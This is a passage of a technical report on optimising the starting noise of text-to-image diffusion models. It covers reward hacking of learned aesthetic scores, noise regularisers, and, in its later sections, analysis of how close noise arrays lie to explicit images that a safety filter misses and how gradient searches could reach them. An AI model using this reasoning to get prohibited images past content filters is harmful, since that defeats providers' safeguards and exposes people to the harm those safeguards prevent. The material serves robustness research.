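which is zero only when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$. If 50 updates don't produce a good enough array, the program draws a new one and starts again, up to five times. An image took 18.9 seconds on average, compared with 8.3 without the search. Without the penalty, the noise could drift away from the normal distribution and the images became distorted. In a small study, 12 volunteers chose InitNO's image over those of six other methods in 63% of their votes.

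Dou and colleagues keep the many-step generator and leave out most of the product. Their Shortcut Diffusion Optimization is easiest to follow in the notation of flow matching, where $u$ is the velocity that the network predicts. With $T$ equal steps, the final latent is the initial noise minus a sum of small moves:

$$z_0 = z_T - \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(z_t,t).$$

Changing $z_T$ affects the result directly, through the first term, and indirectly, because every later latent depends on it. Full backpropagation tracks all of these effects. The shortcut treats every move except the first as a constant, which leaves

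$$g_T \approx \left(I-\frac1T\,\frac{\partial u(z_T,T)}{\partial z_T}\right)^{\!\top} g_0.$$

The generator runs all its steps forwards, but the software stores and backpropagates through only one. With 50 steps, the network's derivative has a weight of one fiftieth. Unless that derivative is large, the resulting gradient is close to $g_0$, so the method changes the noise in nearly the same way as it would change the final latent.

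Dou and colleagues prove that the error in this gradient is at most $\lambda^2\rho/(1-\lambda)$, where $\rho$ is an upper limit on how steep the score can be. The $\lambda$ term comes from parallel sampling, which starts with a guess of the whole denoising trajectory and refines it repeatedly. It measures how much of the difference between two guesses remains after one round of refinement. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the error is at most about $0.01\rho$, but if $\lambda$ is 0.9, the limit is $8.1\rho$, which is too loose to be useful. Dou and colleagues infer that $\lambda$ is small from how quickly parallel samplers converge in practice.

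These are the costs of computing one gradient for a latent diffusion model:

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut Diffusion Optimization | 1.91 s | 10.3 GB |
| AdjointDPM | 17.12 s | 15.9 GB |
| DOODL | 27.20 s | 18.6 GB |

The paper's headline figure of about 90% is the reduction in running time compared with AdjointDPM. Memory use falls by about 35%. At these speeds, the hundred updates used for the aesthetic test would take about three minutes, compared with 29 for AdjointDPM and 45 for DOODL. Both older methods do extra computation to save memory, so the shortcut would save less time over plain backpropagation on a machine with enough memory. The rough gradient didn't hurt the result, as the shortcut's average Aesthetic Score was 9.13, slightly above the older methods' 8.96 and 9.02.

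### Gradients compared with repeated draws

Keeping the best of many random draws needs little memory and no access to the generator's internals, but its returns diminish quickly. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 draws averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.5, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2.

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *MIRA* that the best of 30 to 50 images from Stable Diffusion v1.5 had average Aesthetic Scores between 6.04 and 6.11, compared with 5.37 for a single image. Tang and colleagues sampled repeatedly for ten minutes, enough for about 300 images, and reached 6.53. Their gradient search reached 7.20 in three minutes and 8.59 in its longest run.

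That search started more slowly, scoring only 5.75 after one minute. Using 20 denoising steps instead of 50 raised the one-minute score to 6.77, since each update then takes less computation.

A gradient search can also get stuck at a local peak as it climbs from its one starting array, while repeated random draws can all miss a good region. Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *CARINOX*, tried both methods on SD-Turbo, scoring images by how well they matched the prompt. In their examples, a requested mouse was missing from both the gradient search's result and the best random draw. They then combined the methods by drawing several arrays, improving each with gradients and keeping the best result. Together with a better choice of scores, this raised SD-Turbo's average on a prompt-matching benchmark from 0.39 to 0.57.

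A person who can run the generator but gets only a score back from the scoring network can estimate the gradient by scoring many images. Tang and colleagues tested this by treating the Aesthetic Score as if it came from an online service. The search still worked but took substantially more updates than with the true gradient.

Repeated draws have the advantage that every image is an ordinary sample from the generator, while a gradient search can produce images that the generator would not ordinarily make.

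### Why a search finds the mistakes in a learned score

A learned score is never exactly the quality it stands for. Write it as

$$R(x) = q(x) + e(x),$$

where $q$ is the quality that people would report and $e$ is the network's error. A search that maximises $R$ will accept a rise in $e$ as readily as a rise in $q$. Raising the score without improving the picture is called reward hacking.

Even repeated draws do this a little, because the network has often scored the winning image too high. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and error accounts for a fifth of the variance in the score. On average, the best of 100 images then scores 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and error contributes 0.5 of those standard deviations.

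Gradients make the problem worse because they depend on how steeply the error changes, not on how large it usually is. Suppose raising or lowering one pixel value by one brightness level out of 255 shifts the aesthetic score by 0.000005 points. If a search changes all 786,432 values in the direction that raises the score, and the effects add up, the score rises by nearly 4 points and the picture looks the same. A search over noise or latents can't set every pixel separately, so it can use such patterns only as far as the decoder can produce them.

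The scoring network was trained on ordinary pictures, so its ratings also become less reliable as a search moves towards strange ones.

Scores that make different mistakes can partly correct each other. When Eyring and colleagues used ReNO to optimise only CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, the Aesthetic Score of SD-Turbo's images fell from 5.65 to 5.48. When they optimised four scores together, prompt matching improved and the Aesthetic Score rose to 5.70. But three of those four scores are built on CLIP, so they probably share some errors. Eyring and colleagues also limit the number of updates, and they don't want the search to find the highest-scoring noise, because it is likely to produce an image that exploits the scoring networks.

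### Direct Noise Optimization's check on the noise

Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In one, the optimised images exploit a shortcut in the score, so they look much like ordinary images but score far higher. In the other, out-of-distribution reward hacking, the optimised images are ones the generator would not normally produce. Their paper deals with the second kind.

In their clearest example, they asked Stable Diffusion v1.5 for a black duck and optimised the noise using brightness, the average of all pixel values, as the score. After 50 updates the duck was white. In a simpler test, they trained a small diffusion model to produce points on a ring and rewarded points for being close to a target outside it. After 1,000 updates, every point had left the ring.

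They trace this to improbable noise. The denoising network was trained on normally distributed noise, and a search can produce arrays that random sampling practically never would. This is easy to overlook because an array can have a high probability density and still be unlike anything random sampling produces. An array of zeros has the highest density of any array, but its length is 0, while typical arrays all have a length close to 128.

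ReNO controls the length of the noise with a term that is largest when the length is about 128. This rules out the array of zeros but not every array that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. For example, adding 0.1 to every entry of a random array raises its expected length only from 128 to about 128.6, which is within the normal variation between random arrays. Yet an average of 0.1 over 16,384 independent entries is almost impossible by chance.

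The probability regulariser in Direct Noise Optimization does catch this. It cuts the noise into $m$ short vectors $v_i$ of length $k$, and measures how far their mean is from zero and how far their covariance is from the identity matrix:

$$M_1=\Big\lVert\frac1m\sum_i v_i\Big\rVert,\qquad M_2=\Big\lVert\frac1m\sum_i v_iv_i^{\top}-I\Big\rVert.$$

Known inequalities give an upper bound on the probability that random noise produces values this large. For the mean, the bound is $2e^{-mM_1^2/(2k)}$, or 1 if that is smaller. With the default $k=2$, the shifted array has $m=8{,}192$ and $M_1\approx0.14$, so the bound is about $3\times10^{-18}$. The software repeats the check with the entries randomly shuffled, to catch patterns that a single way of dividing the array would miss. It then adds the weighted logarithms of these bounds to the score, so that improbable noise scores lower.

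To test the regulariser, Tang and colleagues asked for black animals while rewarding brightness, and for white animals while rewarding darkness, with 1,000 random seeds for each. The reward rose slightly more slowly with the regulariser, but the images matched their prompts much better throughout, according to two automatic measures. Among images of nearly the same brightness, those made without the regulariser were more likely to show an animal of the wrong colour.

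The regulariser made less difference with scores learned from human preferences. When the search optimised the Aesthetic Score, the regulariser barely affected its speed but stopped two other quality scores from falling. This is some evidence that the improvement was real, though those two scores are also learned and could share the Aesthetic Score's errors.

### MIRA's objection

Zhai and colleagues argue that controlling the noise isn't enough, because arrays that are close together can still produce very different images. Their proof uses a simple process in place of a real generator. Each step multiplies a number by $a$, with $|a|>1$, and adds random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Two starting values $z_1$ and $z_2$ then lead to two distributions of results, whose Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, equals

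$$\frac{a^{2T}(a^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(a^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2.$$

For long runs the factor in front approaches $(a^2-1)/2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=1$ this is 1.5 if $a=2$ and 49.5 if $a=10$, and it grows without limit as $a$ does. So no single rule about distance in noise works for every generator. But for any one generator in this simple model the factor is fixed, so starting values that are close enough give similar results. The proof does not establish how large the factor is for Stable Diffusion.

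It also doesn't quite address Tang and colleagues' regulariser. Zhai and colleagues describe the earlier method as limiting how much the noise changes, but the regulariser checks whether the noise looks like a random sample, however far it has moved from the starting noise. Two independent random arrays both pass this check, although they are about 181 apart.

The experiments are stronger evidence because Zhai and colleagues ran Direct Noise Optimization with its regulariser on. Their own method, MIRA, penalises changes in the images rather than in the noise. It estimates how far the distribution of images has moved by comparing the denoising network's outputs along the new trajectory with those along the original one. The estimate is approximate and can be negative, unlike a true divergence.

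They optimised the Aesthetic Score for 45 animal prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.5:

| | Unoptimised | Direct Noise Optimization | MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Aesthetic Score | 5.37 | 9.04 | 5.65 |
| CLIPScore (match to the prompt) | not given | 22.96 | 25.96 |
| CMMD (distance from ordinary images) | not given | 0.281 | 0.063 |
| Preferred to the unoptimised image by GPT-4o | not applicable | 42% | 60% |

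Direct Noise Optimization raised the score by more than 3.6 points, but OpenAI's GPT-4o rated its images above unoptimised ones less than half the time. One high-scoring image for a prompt about a fly didn't show a fly. When the score rewarded darkness, a prompt for a white cat produced an almost black image. In a study with 100 volunteers, participants preferred MIRA's images to those from Direct Noise Optimization in 80% of comparisons.

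The case for MIRA is weaker. It raised the Aesthetic Score by only 0.28 points in five minutes, while picking the best of 30 random images raised it by about 0.68 in under a minute. MIRA avoids reward hacking partly by optimising very little. Its 60% win rate against unoptimised images is 27 wins out of 45, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in nine. With equal time for both methods, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images to the best of 50 random draws in 53% of cases. The instructions to GPT-4o also specified soft lighting and no overly vibrant colours, which may have favoured MIRA. On the newer SDXL model, people preferred MIRA to Direct Noise Optimization only 56% of the time, so reward hacking may be less severe there, or MIRA may help less.

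Both methods keep the images looking normal, so they mainly address out-of-distribution reward hacking. Neither corrects the scoring network, so an image can satisfy both and still get the wrong score.

### A test on an object classifier

A filter miss would be an ordinary-looking image with the wrong score. Dou and colleagues tested something similar on ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They generated 100 images for each of 13 randomly chosen classes and set aside the 121 that ResNet-50 already misclassified. For each of the remaining 1,179, they searched for a change to the noise array that would make ResNet-50 misclassify the resulting image, with a small limit on how much each entry could change.

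| Method | Classifier fooled | Average image change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut Diffusion Optimization | 96.3% | 0.023 |
| AdjointDPM | 52.5% | 0.098 |
| DOODL | 51.6% | 0.084 |

LPIPS is an automatic measure of how different two images look, with 0 for identical images. The shortcut succeeded on about 1,135 images and changed them very little. The search made classifier errors nearly certain, whereas the classifier had made mistakes on only 9% of the images before any search.

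Surprisingly, the rough gradient did much better than two methods that aim for the exact one. Dou and colleagues think information from the classifier gets lost over a long chain of steps. The number and size of the updates may also have suited the rough gradient better. Either way, the 52% for the older methods was a poor guide to how vulnerable the classifier was.

Dou and colleagues present the test as a warning about harmful content, but it involved neither explicit images nor a safety filter. The result may not apply to searches for explicit images that filters miss, because the two settings differ in several ways.

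The search had access to ResNet-50's weights, so it could compute the exact gradient. A company's filter may return only a verdict. The test doesn't show that images found with one classifier would fool another whose weights are secret.

Fooling ResNet-50 is also easier because many of its 1,000 classes are similar, such as related breeds of dog, and any wrong answer counted as a success. To pass a safety filter, a prohibited image's score has to fall below the filter's threshold, which may take a much larger change. The size of that change depends on the filter and on how strictly the provider sets it.

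The picture would have to remain explicit while its score fell. Dou and colleagues relied on LPIPS and example images, and didn't ask people whether the objects were still recognisable. Most probably were, because the changes were so small, but a search that needs larger changes could remove the original content.

The generator in this test made 128-by-128-pixel images and appears to have worked directly on pixels. If so, its output could go to the classifier without a decoder, whereas Stable Diffusion or FLUX would first have to decode latents into an image.

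The search succeeded within a small limit on the noise, so for ResNet-50, misclassified images lie very near correctly classified ones. The test does not establish that the same is true of explicit images and a safety filter.

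## How near the missed images lie in noise space

If random noise produces a miss with a known probability, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far most noise arrays can be from a miss. If that probability is 1%, at least half of all arrays lie within 2.33 of a miss, while two random arrays lie about 181 apart. Dou and colleagues found nearby misclassified images by searching, for one classifier, ResNet-50. The inequality holds for every classifier, but it doesn't show how to find the nearby miss or guarantee that the two arrays produce similar pictures.

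### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

With a fixed prompt and a deterministic sampler, each noise array produces exactly one image. Let $M$ be the set of arrays whose image is a miss, and let $p$ be the probability that a random array belongs to $M$.

Now enlarge $M$ by adding every array within a distance $t$ of it, and call the result $M_t$. (In this section $t$ is a distance, not a denoising step.) The inequality is

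$$P(M_t)\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+t\big),$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $a$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability back into the matching number. In words, a set with probability $p$ has to be close to a large share of all arrays, and the formula gives the smallest share possible. Sudakov and Tsirelson proved this first and Borell proved it independently, according to *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012).

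The set can have any shape and any number of separate pieces, so the design of the filter and the generator doesn't matter. To find the distance that covers half of all arrays, set the right-hand side to one half. Since $\Phi(0)=0.5$, this gives $t=-\Phi^{-1}(p)$. For Stable Diffusion v1, whose noise has 16,384 entries and a typical length of 128, the results are:

| Chance $p$ of a miss | At least half of arrays lie within | As a share of 128 | At least 99% lie within |
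|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.8% | 4.65 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 2.4% | 5.42 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 3.7% | 7.08 |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 4.7% | 8.32 |

The distance grows slowly as misses become rarer. Cutting $p$ from 1% to 0.1% makes a search by repeated random draws ten times as long, but increases the distance to the nearest miss only from 2.33 to 3.09. Even at $p=10^{-100}$, where random draws would almost never find a miss, the distance is about 21.3, or 17% of the typical length of a noise vector.

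A second filter also helps less than one might expect. If every image from the prompt is prohibited and two filters each independently miss 1% of them, 0.01% of arrays produce images that get past both, and the distance rises to 3.72. It rises by less if the filters share errors, as real ones tend to.

Here $p$ is the chance that a random array gives an explicit image that the filter misses. In the earlier example, where one image in five is explicit and the filter misses 1% of those, $p$ is 0.2% and the distance is 2.88.

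With a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, the inequality applies to all the noise together. A 50-step run uses about 820,000 random numbers, which form a vector with a typical length of about 905. The distance for $p=1\%$ is still 2.33, or 0.26% of that length.

In *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) found that Stable Diffusion's images get worse as the length of the noise moves away from 128. A simple check could reject strange arrays like these, but it would barely change the distance to the nearest miss, because $p$ counts misses that arise by chance, and nearly all of those come from ordinary arrays. Suppose a check accepts 99.99% of random arrays. The misses it accepts then have a probability of at least 0.99%, and the distance to the nearest of them is still 2.33 to two decimal places.

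### The worst case is a half-space

The number of entries doesn't appear in the formula, and a simple example shows why. For any fixed vector $w$ of length 1 in noise space, the product $w\cdot z$ measures how far an array $z$ extends in the direction of $w$. If $z$ is random noise, this product has a standard normal distribution, whether the array has 10 entries or 16,384. If the misses are exactly the arrays with $w\cdot z\ge b$, they fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

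Setting $b=2.33$ gives a half-space with probability 1%. An array with $w\cdot z=0$ has to move 2.33 to reach it. Half of all arrays have a larger value and lie closer, and the other half lie farther away. In general,

$$P(M_t)=P(w\cdot z\ge b-t)=\Phi(t-b)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+t\big),$$

because $b=-\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The half-space therefore attains the bound exactly, and nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the shape of the set. Almost all of an array's length of 128 comes from the other 16,383 directions, which have no effect on whether it is a miss.

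*Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) reports that it took about 25 years after the first proofs to work out exactly which sets attain the bound. If the misses don't form a half-space, more arrays lie close to them than the minimum the formula gives.

Real classifiers' errors sometimes come close to this worst case. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses an artificial dataset of points on high-dimensional spheres. The worst case there is a cap, the piece of a sphere that a half-space cuts off. For three trained networks, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest distance that their error rates allowed.

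The match is rougher for images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) takes a classifier's error rate on noisy copies of an image and predicts the distance to the nearest error as if the errors filled a half-space. For one image the prediction was 0.081, and a gradient search found an error at 0.159. For another the prediction was 0.246, and the search found an error at 0.189. Both predictions were within a factor of two of the distance found. A search doesn't always find the nearest error, so the nearest one to the first image may be closer than 0.159.

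### From nearby noise to nearby images

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses the inequality to argue that every classifier has errors close to ordinary images. The argument has three premises.

They first assume that a function $g$ turns an array of independent standard normal numbers into an image. Latent diffusion with a fixed prompt and a deterministic sampler fits this assumption, although their experiments used a GAN, an older kind of generator that makes an image in one pass.

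The result assumes only that the classifier is a function that gives each image one of $K$ labels, so it applies to any future design.

The premise that does most of the work is smoothness. Nearby arrays have to give nearby images:

$$\lVert g(z)-g(z')\rVert\le\omega\big(\lVert z-z'\rVert\big),$$

where $\omega$ is an increasing function. In the simplest case $\omega(t)=Lt$, and $L$, the Lipschitz constant, is the most by which the generator stretches any distance.

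The proof takes the classes one at a time. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a random array gives an image with any label other than $i$. By the inequality, the arrays within $\omega^{-1}(\eta)$ of that set have probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q_i)+\omega^{-1}(\eta))$. Subtracting $q_i$ leaves the arrays of class $i$ that have a different label nearby, and smoothness keeps the two images within $\eta$ of each other. Adding up the classes shows that the share of images with a differently labelled image within $\eta$ is at least

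$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_i)+\omega^{-1}(\eta)\big)-q_i\Big].$$

If no class contains more than half of the images, this puts over 80% of images within $2L$ of an image with a different label. How small that distance is depends on the generator. If the images are scaled to a typical length of 128, like the noise, $2L$ is 1.6% of an image's length when $L=1$. When $L=64$, it equals the whole length, and the two images need not look alike.

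$L$ may not be small for text-to-image models. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) cites earlier work in which slight changes to the initial noise greatly altered the image, and Zhai and colleagues made a similar point about noise distance in their paper on MIRA. This objection does not affect the distances in the first table because, as Fawzi and colleagues point out, the inequality needs no smoothness when it measures distance in the noise alone.

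They tested the theory on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as birds and trucks. Their GANs used 100 noise values. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of generated images had a different label, as a share of the typical length of the noise or the image:

| Dataset and distance | Theoretical limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|
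| SVHN, noise | 1.6% | 0.61% to 0.66% |
| SVHN, image | 36% | 3.1% to 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 1.6% | 0.25% to 0.36% |
| CIFAR-10, image | 10% | 0.48% to 0.83% |

In noise space, the label changed at a distance two to six times smaller than the maximum the theory allows. In image space, the distance was at least eleven times smaller than the maximum, partly because $\omega$ has to account for the generator's most extreme stretching.

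The shape of the regions where a filter misses images can explain gaps like these. Fawzi and colleagues consider a classifier whose two labels alternate across noise space like the squares of a checkerboard with sides of length 1. In $d$ dimensions, the share of arrays within $t$ of the other label is at least $1-(1-t)^d$. With 16,384 dimensions and $t=0.001$, that share is more than 99.9999%, compared with 0.08% for two half-spaces with the same probabilities. A filter whose misses are scattered through noise space could therefore be far more vulnerable than the first table suggests.

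For a safety filter, however, the theorem guarantees only a change of label. That change is not always a mistake, because the nearby picture that the filter passes may be harmless.

### A version that counts mistakes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, compare the classifier's label with the true one and apply the inequality to the arrays whose images the classifier mislabels. They also give each class its own generator, which must be smooth around most arrays rather than all. This suits images better, because an image of a cat need not change smoothly into one of an aeroplane.

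For one class with error rate $\alpha$, the share of images with a mistake within $\eta$ is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\frac{\eta}{L}\right)-\delta,$$

where $L$ now limits the stretching near a given array and $\delta$ is the probability that this local limit fails. With $\eta=L$, an error rate of 5% and a negligible $\delta$, about 26% of images have a mistake in range.

This is much closer to the question about filters. A single prompt replaces the class, and the judges' verdict is the true label. The mistakes also include false alarms, but the inequality holds for any set, so the same proof works for misses alone with $p$ in place of $\alpha$.

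Zhang and colleagues then compared the theory with classifiers trained to resist small alterations. They used BigGAN, which turns 120 noise values into a picture, to generate images of ten classes, and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. These are the shares of images that a classifier could get right, or did get right, when an attacker changed the pixels by up to a given distance:

| Size of change | Highest share the theory allows | Best classifier tested |
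|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The best classifier was 83.4% accurate without any attack. Attacks at a distance of 2 lowered its accuracy by about 34 percentage points, while the theory predicted hardly any loss. The inequality therefore doesn't explain why these classifiers were so easy to fool. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better training might close the gap, or that the weakness has some other cause. They reject the claim that such errors are inevitable for real images.

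The attacks in this table could change any pixel. In another test, Zhang and colleagues allowed only images that the generator could produce, a restriction that also applies to someone searching over noise. The classifiers did much better and came closer to the theoretical limit. This is only mildly encouraging for a provider, because the restricted search was difficult to run and may have missed errors that a better search would find. It had poor starting points and a setting that needed separate tuning for each image.

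### Directions that matter and directions that don't

Random noise is equally likely to point in any direction, but a generator does not respond equally to all directions. *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for flow matching, assuming that realistic images form a thin curved surface within the space of all pixel arrays. A small change during generation then has one part along the surface, which leads to a different realistic image, and another pointing away from it.

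They prove that the part pointing away shrinks as generation proceeds. If $s$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image, a change made at $s_0$ has shrunk by time $s$ to a fraction

$$\frac{1-s}{1-s_0}$$

of its original size. Halfway through, at $s_0=0.5$, a change of this kind has 2% of its size left by $s=0.99$. The part along the surface doesn't die out. The proof covers tiny changes and an idealised form of training that pairs noise with images optimally.

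Fukumizu and colleagues got results consistent with this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They made random changes of length 2 to the initial noise, and every result was still a proper digit. Only 24 directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the images. When they made the changes three quarters of the way through generation, which left less time for shrinking, accounting for the same share took 181 directions.

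They also trained a model on CIFAR-10, whose images and noise arrays have 3,072 entries. They moved the initial noise by about 0.55, or 1% of its typical length. Moving it in random directions left pictures of an aeroplane and a car almost unchanged. They then computed the directions to which the finished image was most sensitive. Moving the noise the same distance along those changed the shape of the aeroplane and of the front or side of the car. Directions to which the image was less sensitive had visibly weaker effects.

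If 100 of the 3,072 directions matter, a random step has on average only about 3% of its squared length in them. This may also affect the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who estimated $L$ by trying random points near each array. They acknowledge that their method underestimates $L$, and random points are a poor way to find the directions that stretch most. A larger $L$ would make the theoretical guarantee even weaker.

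The CIFAR-10 model makes tiny pictures without a prompt or a decoder, so its results may not carry over in detail to Stable Diffusion or FLUX. Fukumizu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't apply directly to rectified flow, a related method. But *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) describes the same kind of imbalance in text-to-image models. Its method runs the model once near the start of generation to estimate a direction that is sensitive to the prompt, then uses it to adjust the noise. The resulting images were better and matched their prompts more closely.

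### Reaching a nearby miss

A random step of the right length almost never reaches the miss. For an array that lies 2.33 from the half-space described earlier, a random step of length 2.33 typically moves it only about $2.33/128\approx0.018$ towards or away from the boundary. A typical random step would have to be about 298 long to cover the distance, while a completely new random array is only 181 away. Someone without information about direction might as well draw a new array.

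A person who can set only the seed can't use this nearness. A 32-bit seed can select 4.3 billion arrays, and the closest of them to any given array is typically about 175 away.

The gradient gives the search a direction. In the half-space example, it points straight at the boundary from everywhere, so the arrangement that keeps misses farthest away is also the easiest to search. Scattered misses lie closer, but the gradient may lead towards a local peak instead of the nearest miss. The inequality doesn't show which of these difficulties a real filter presents, because it contains no information about the shape of $M$.

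The nearest miss can also be a different picture. Every array in $M$ gives an explicit image that the filter misses, but the person's pose or the whole scene may have changed. The flow-matching results make this more likely, since the changes to the noise that persist through generation are the ones that alter the picture. This doesn't matter to someone who wants any explicit image that passes, but the distance in noise guarantees very little to someone who wants to get one particular blocked image through.

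The guarantee also covers half of all arrays, not half of those that give blocked images. If only one array in five gives an explicit image, all the arrays that give blocked images could be in the other half. The enlarged set has to contain 90% of all arrays to be sure of covering at least half of those that give explicit images. With $p=0.2\%$, this raises the distance from 2.88 to 4.16, which is still only 3.3% of the typical length.

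If $p$ is zero, the inequality gives no distance. The filter could be perfect for that prompt, the generator could be unable to produce the images the filter would miss, or misses could exist but be so isolated that their total probability is zero. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes many theories of this kind as starting from a nonzero error rate, and discusses a 2019 result that doesn't. That result depends on how close together the classes lie, so it concerns altered images that keep their original label. It doesn't carry over easily to a search over noise, where people have to judge each new image.

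A provider can't prove by testing that $p$ is zero. Although the filter missed none of the 2,000 prohibited images in the earlier test, its true miss rate could still be 0.15%. At that rate, if every image from the prompt is prohibited, at least half of all arrays would lie within 2.97 of a miss.

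## What the decoder suppresses and what it lets through

The decoder makes it harder to change a classifier's score with faint, pixel-level patterns, but someone who chooses the latent can still fool the classifier. In a 2026 test on ordinary object classifiers, searches over Stable Diffusion latents succeeded about nine times in ten or more, using coarse changes that viewers usually noticed. The visibility of these changes should reassure a provider only if they would also make an explicit image unrecognisable, which the test didn't examine.

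### From a latent change to a score

Suppose a classifier scores how much a picture looks like a bowl of lemons, and someone adds a small change $\delta$ to the final latent $z$. The picture changes by approximately $J\delta$:

$$D(z+\delta)\approx D(z)+J\delta,$$

where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian, which earlier formulas called $J_D$. For Stable Diffusion v1 it has 786,432 rows, one for each pixel value, and 16,384 columns, one for each latent value. Write $g$ for the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the pixels. The score then changes by approximately

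$$C(D(z+\delta))-C(D(z))\approx g^{\top}J\delta.$$

Moving the latent a distance $r$ changes the score by at most about $r\lVert J^{\top}g\rVert$. The length of $J^{\top}g$ therefore measures how sensitive the score is to the latent, just as the length of $g$ measures how sensitive it is to the pixels.

The singular value decomposition of $J$ shows how the decoder affects this sensitivity. It matches each of 16,384 perpendicular latent directions with a pixel pattern $u_i$ of length 1 and a number $\sigma_i$, the singular value. Moving the latent one unit in that direction adds $\sigma_i$ times the pattern to the picture. In these terms,

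$$\lVert J^{\top}g\rVert^2=\sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384}\sigma_i^2\,(u_i^{\top}g)^2.$$

The part of $g$ that is orthogonal to every $u_i$ drops out of the sum, because no small latent change can produce it. This rules out at least 98% of the independent directions in pixel space. Small latent changes can produce the rest, but the same size of change has a much larger effect in some directions than in others, because some singular values are much larger.

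Losing 98% of the directions does not make the score 98% less sensitive. If the reachable patterns have nothing to do with the classifier's gradient, they contain on average 1/48 of its squared length, which is 14% of its length. An earlier example had a faint pattern that changed every pixel value by one brightness level and raised an aesthetic score by nearly 4 points. A change of the same overall size, made only from reachable patterns, would raise it by about 0.6. The wider latents of newer models would allow more:

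| Latent at 512 × 512 | Reachable pixel directions, at most | Share of a random gradient's length | Rise in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | 2.1% | 14% | 0.6 |
| FLUX.1 | 8.3% | 29% | 1.1 |
| FLUX.2 | 16.7% | 41% | 1.6 |
| No decoder | 100% | 100% | 3.9 |

The overlap is probably larger than the table assumes, because real gradients aren't random. A decoder produces edges, shading and textures because natural pictures contain them, and a classifier has to respond to some of the same features to recognise a lemon. The size of the overlap will differ between classifiers.

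The 2.1% limit is also only local, because the Jacobian changes as the latent moves. A longer search can therefore produce pixel patterns that small changes to the starting latent could not.

### A decoder with two directions

A much smaller example shows what unequal singular values do. Let every pixel change consist of just two amounts, one of fine detail and one of coarse structure. The classifier responds more strongly to fine detail, with a gradient of 3 for fine detail and 1 for coarse structure. The decoder passes one fifth of any fine detail in the latent change and all of the coarse structure:

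$$g=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^{\top}g=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The decoder reduces the sensitivity from $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}\approx3.16$ to $\sqrt{0.6^2+1^2}\approx1.17$ and raises coarse structure's share of the squared sensitivity from 10% to 74%. The classifier hasn't changed, but the easiest way to move its score through the latent is now to change coarse structure.

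Someone who wants to raise the score by 1 has these options:

| Method | Length of latent change | Length of pixel change | Coarse share of the squared pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the pixels directly | none | 0.32 | 10% |
| Make the shortest latent change | 0.86 | 0.74 | 99% |
| Reproduce the best pixel edit through the latent | 1.50 | 0.32 | 10% |

The shortest latent change alters the pixels 2.3 times as much as a direct edit, and almost all of that change is coarse. But the decoder still lets fine detail through. The last row shows that the person can get exactly the same faint pattern by moving the latent 1.75 times as far.

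Only a singular value of exactly zero would block a pattern. If the value is small, the latent has to move further to produce the pattern, which matters when something limits how far it can move. Such limits include the linear approximation, which breaks down over longer distances, and the risk of artefacts from unfamiliar latents.

### Measurements of real decoders

The clearest measurement of suppressed fine detail comes from work on image quality. Lin and colleagues took generators whose pictures looked too smooth and trained them further against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. They measured the share of each picture's power in patterns that repeat every two to four pixels. In the two models that generate pixels directly, this share rose from 2.1% to 3.9% for DeCo and from 3.9% to 6.4% for PixelGen. In two latent diffusion models it hardly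 changed. SANA's share rose by 0.1 percentage points to 2.3%, and PixArt-α's fell by 0.2 points to 1.9%.

These models differ in more than their decoders, and the discriminator scored latents instead of pictures in the latent versions behind those figures. So Lin and colleagues also tested PixArt's decoder on its own. They compared changes to the latent with matched changes made directly to pixels, and found that the decoder's response in fine detail was 3.5 to 11 times weaker. The factor of one fifth in the two-direction example falls within this range. They conclude that the decoder greatly weakens gradients for fine detail but does not block them.

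This comparison covered only fine detail, so it doesn't show that coarse structure passes at full strength. A separate measurement suggests that fine detail loses more power than coarse structure. Encoding and decoding real photographs removed roughly 37% of their fine-detail power, and power fell faster towards finer patterns than in the originals. PixArt's latent has the same shape as Stable Diffusion v1's. None of the tests involved fooling a classifier.

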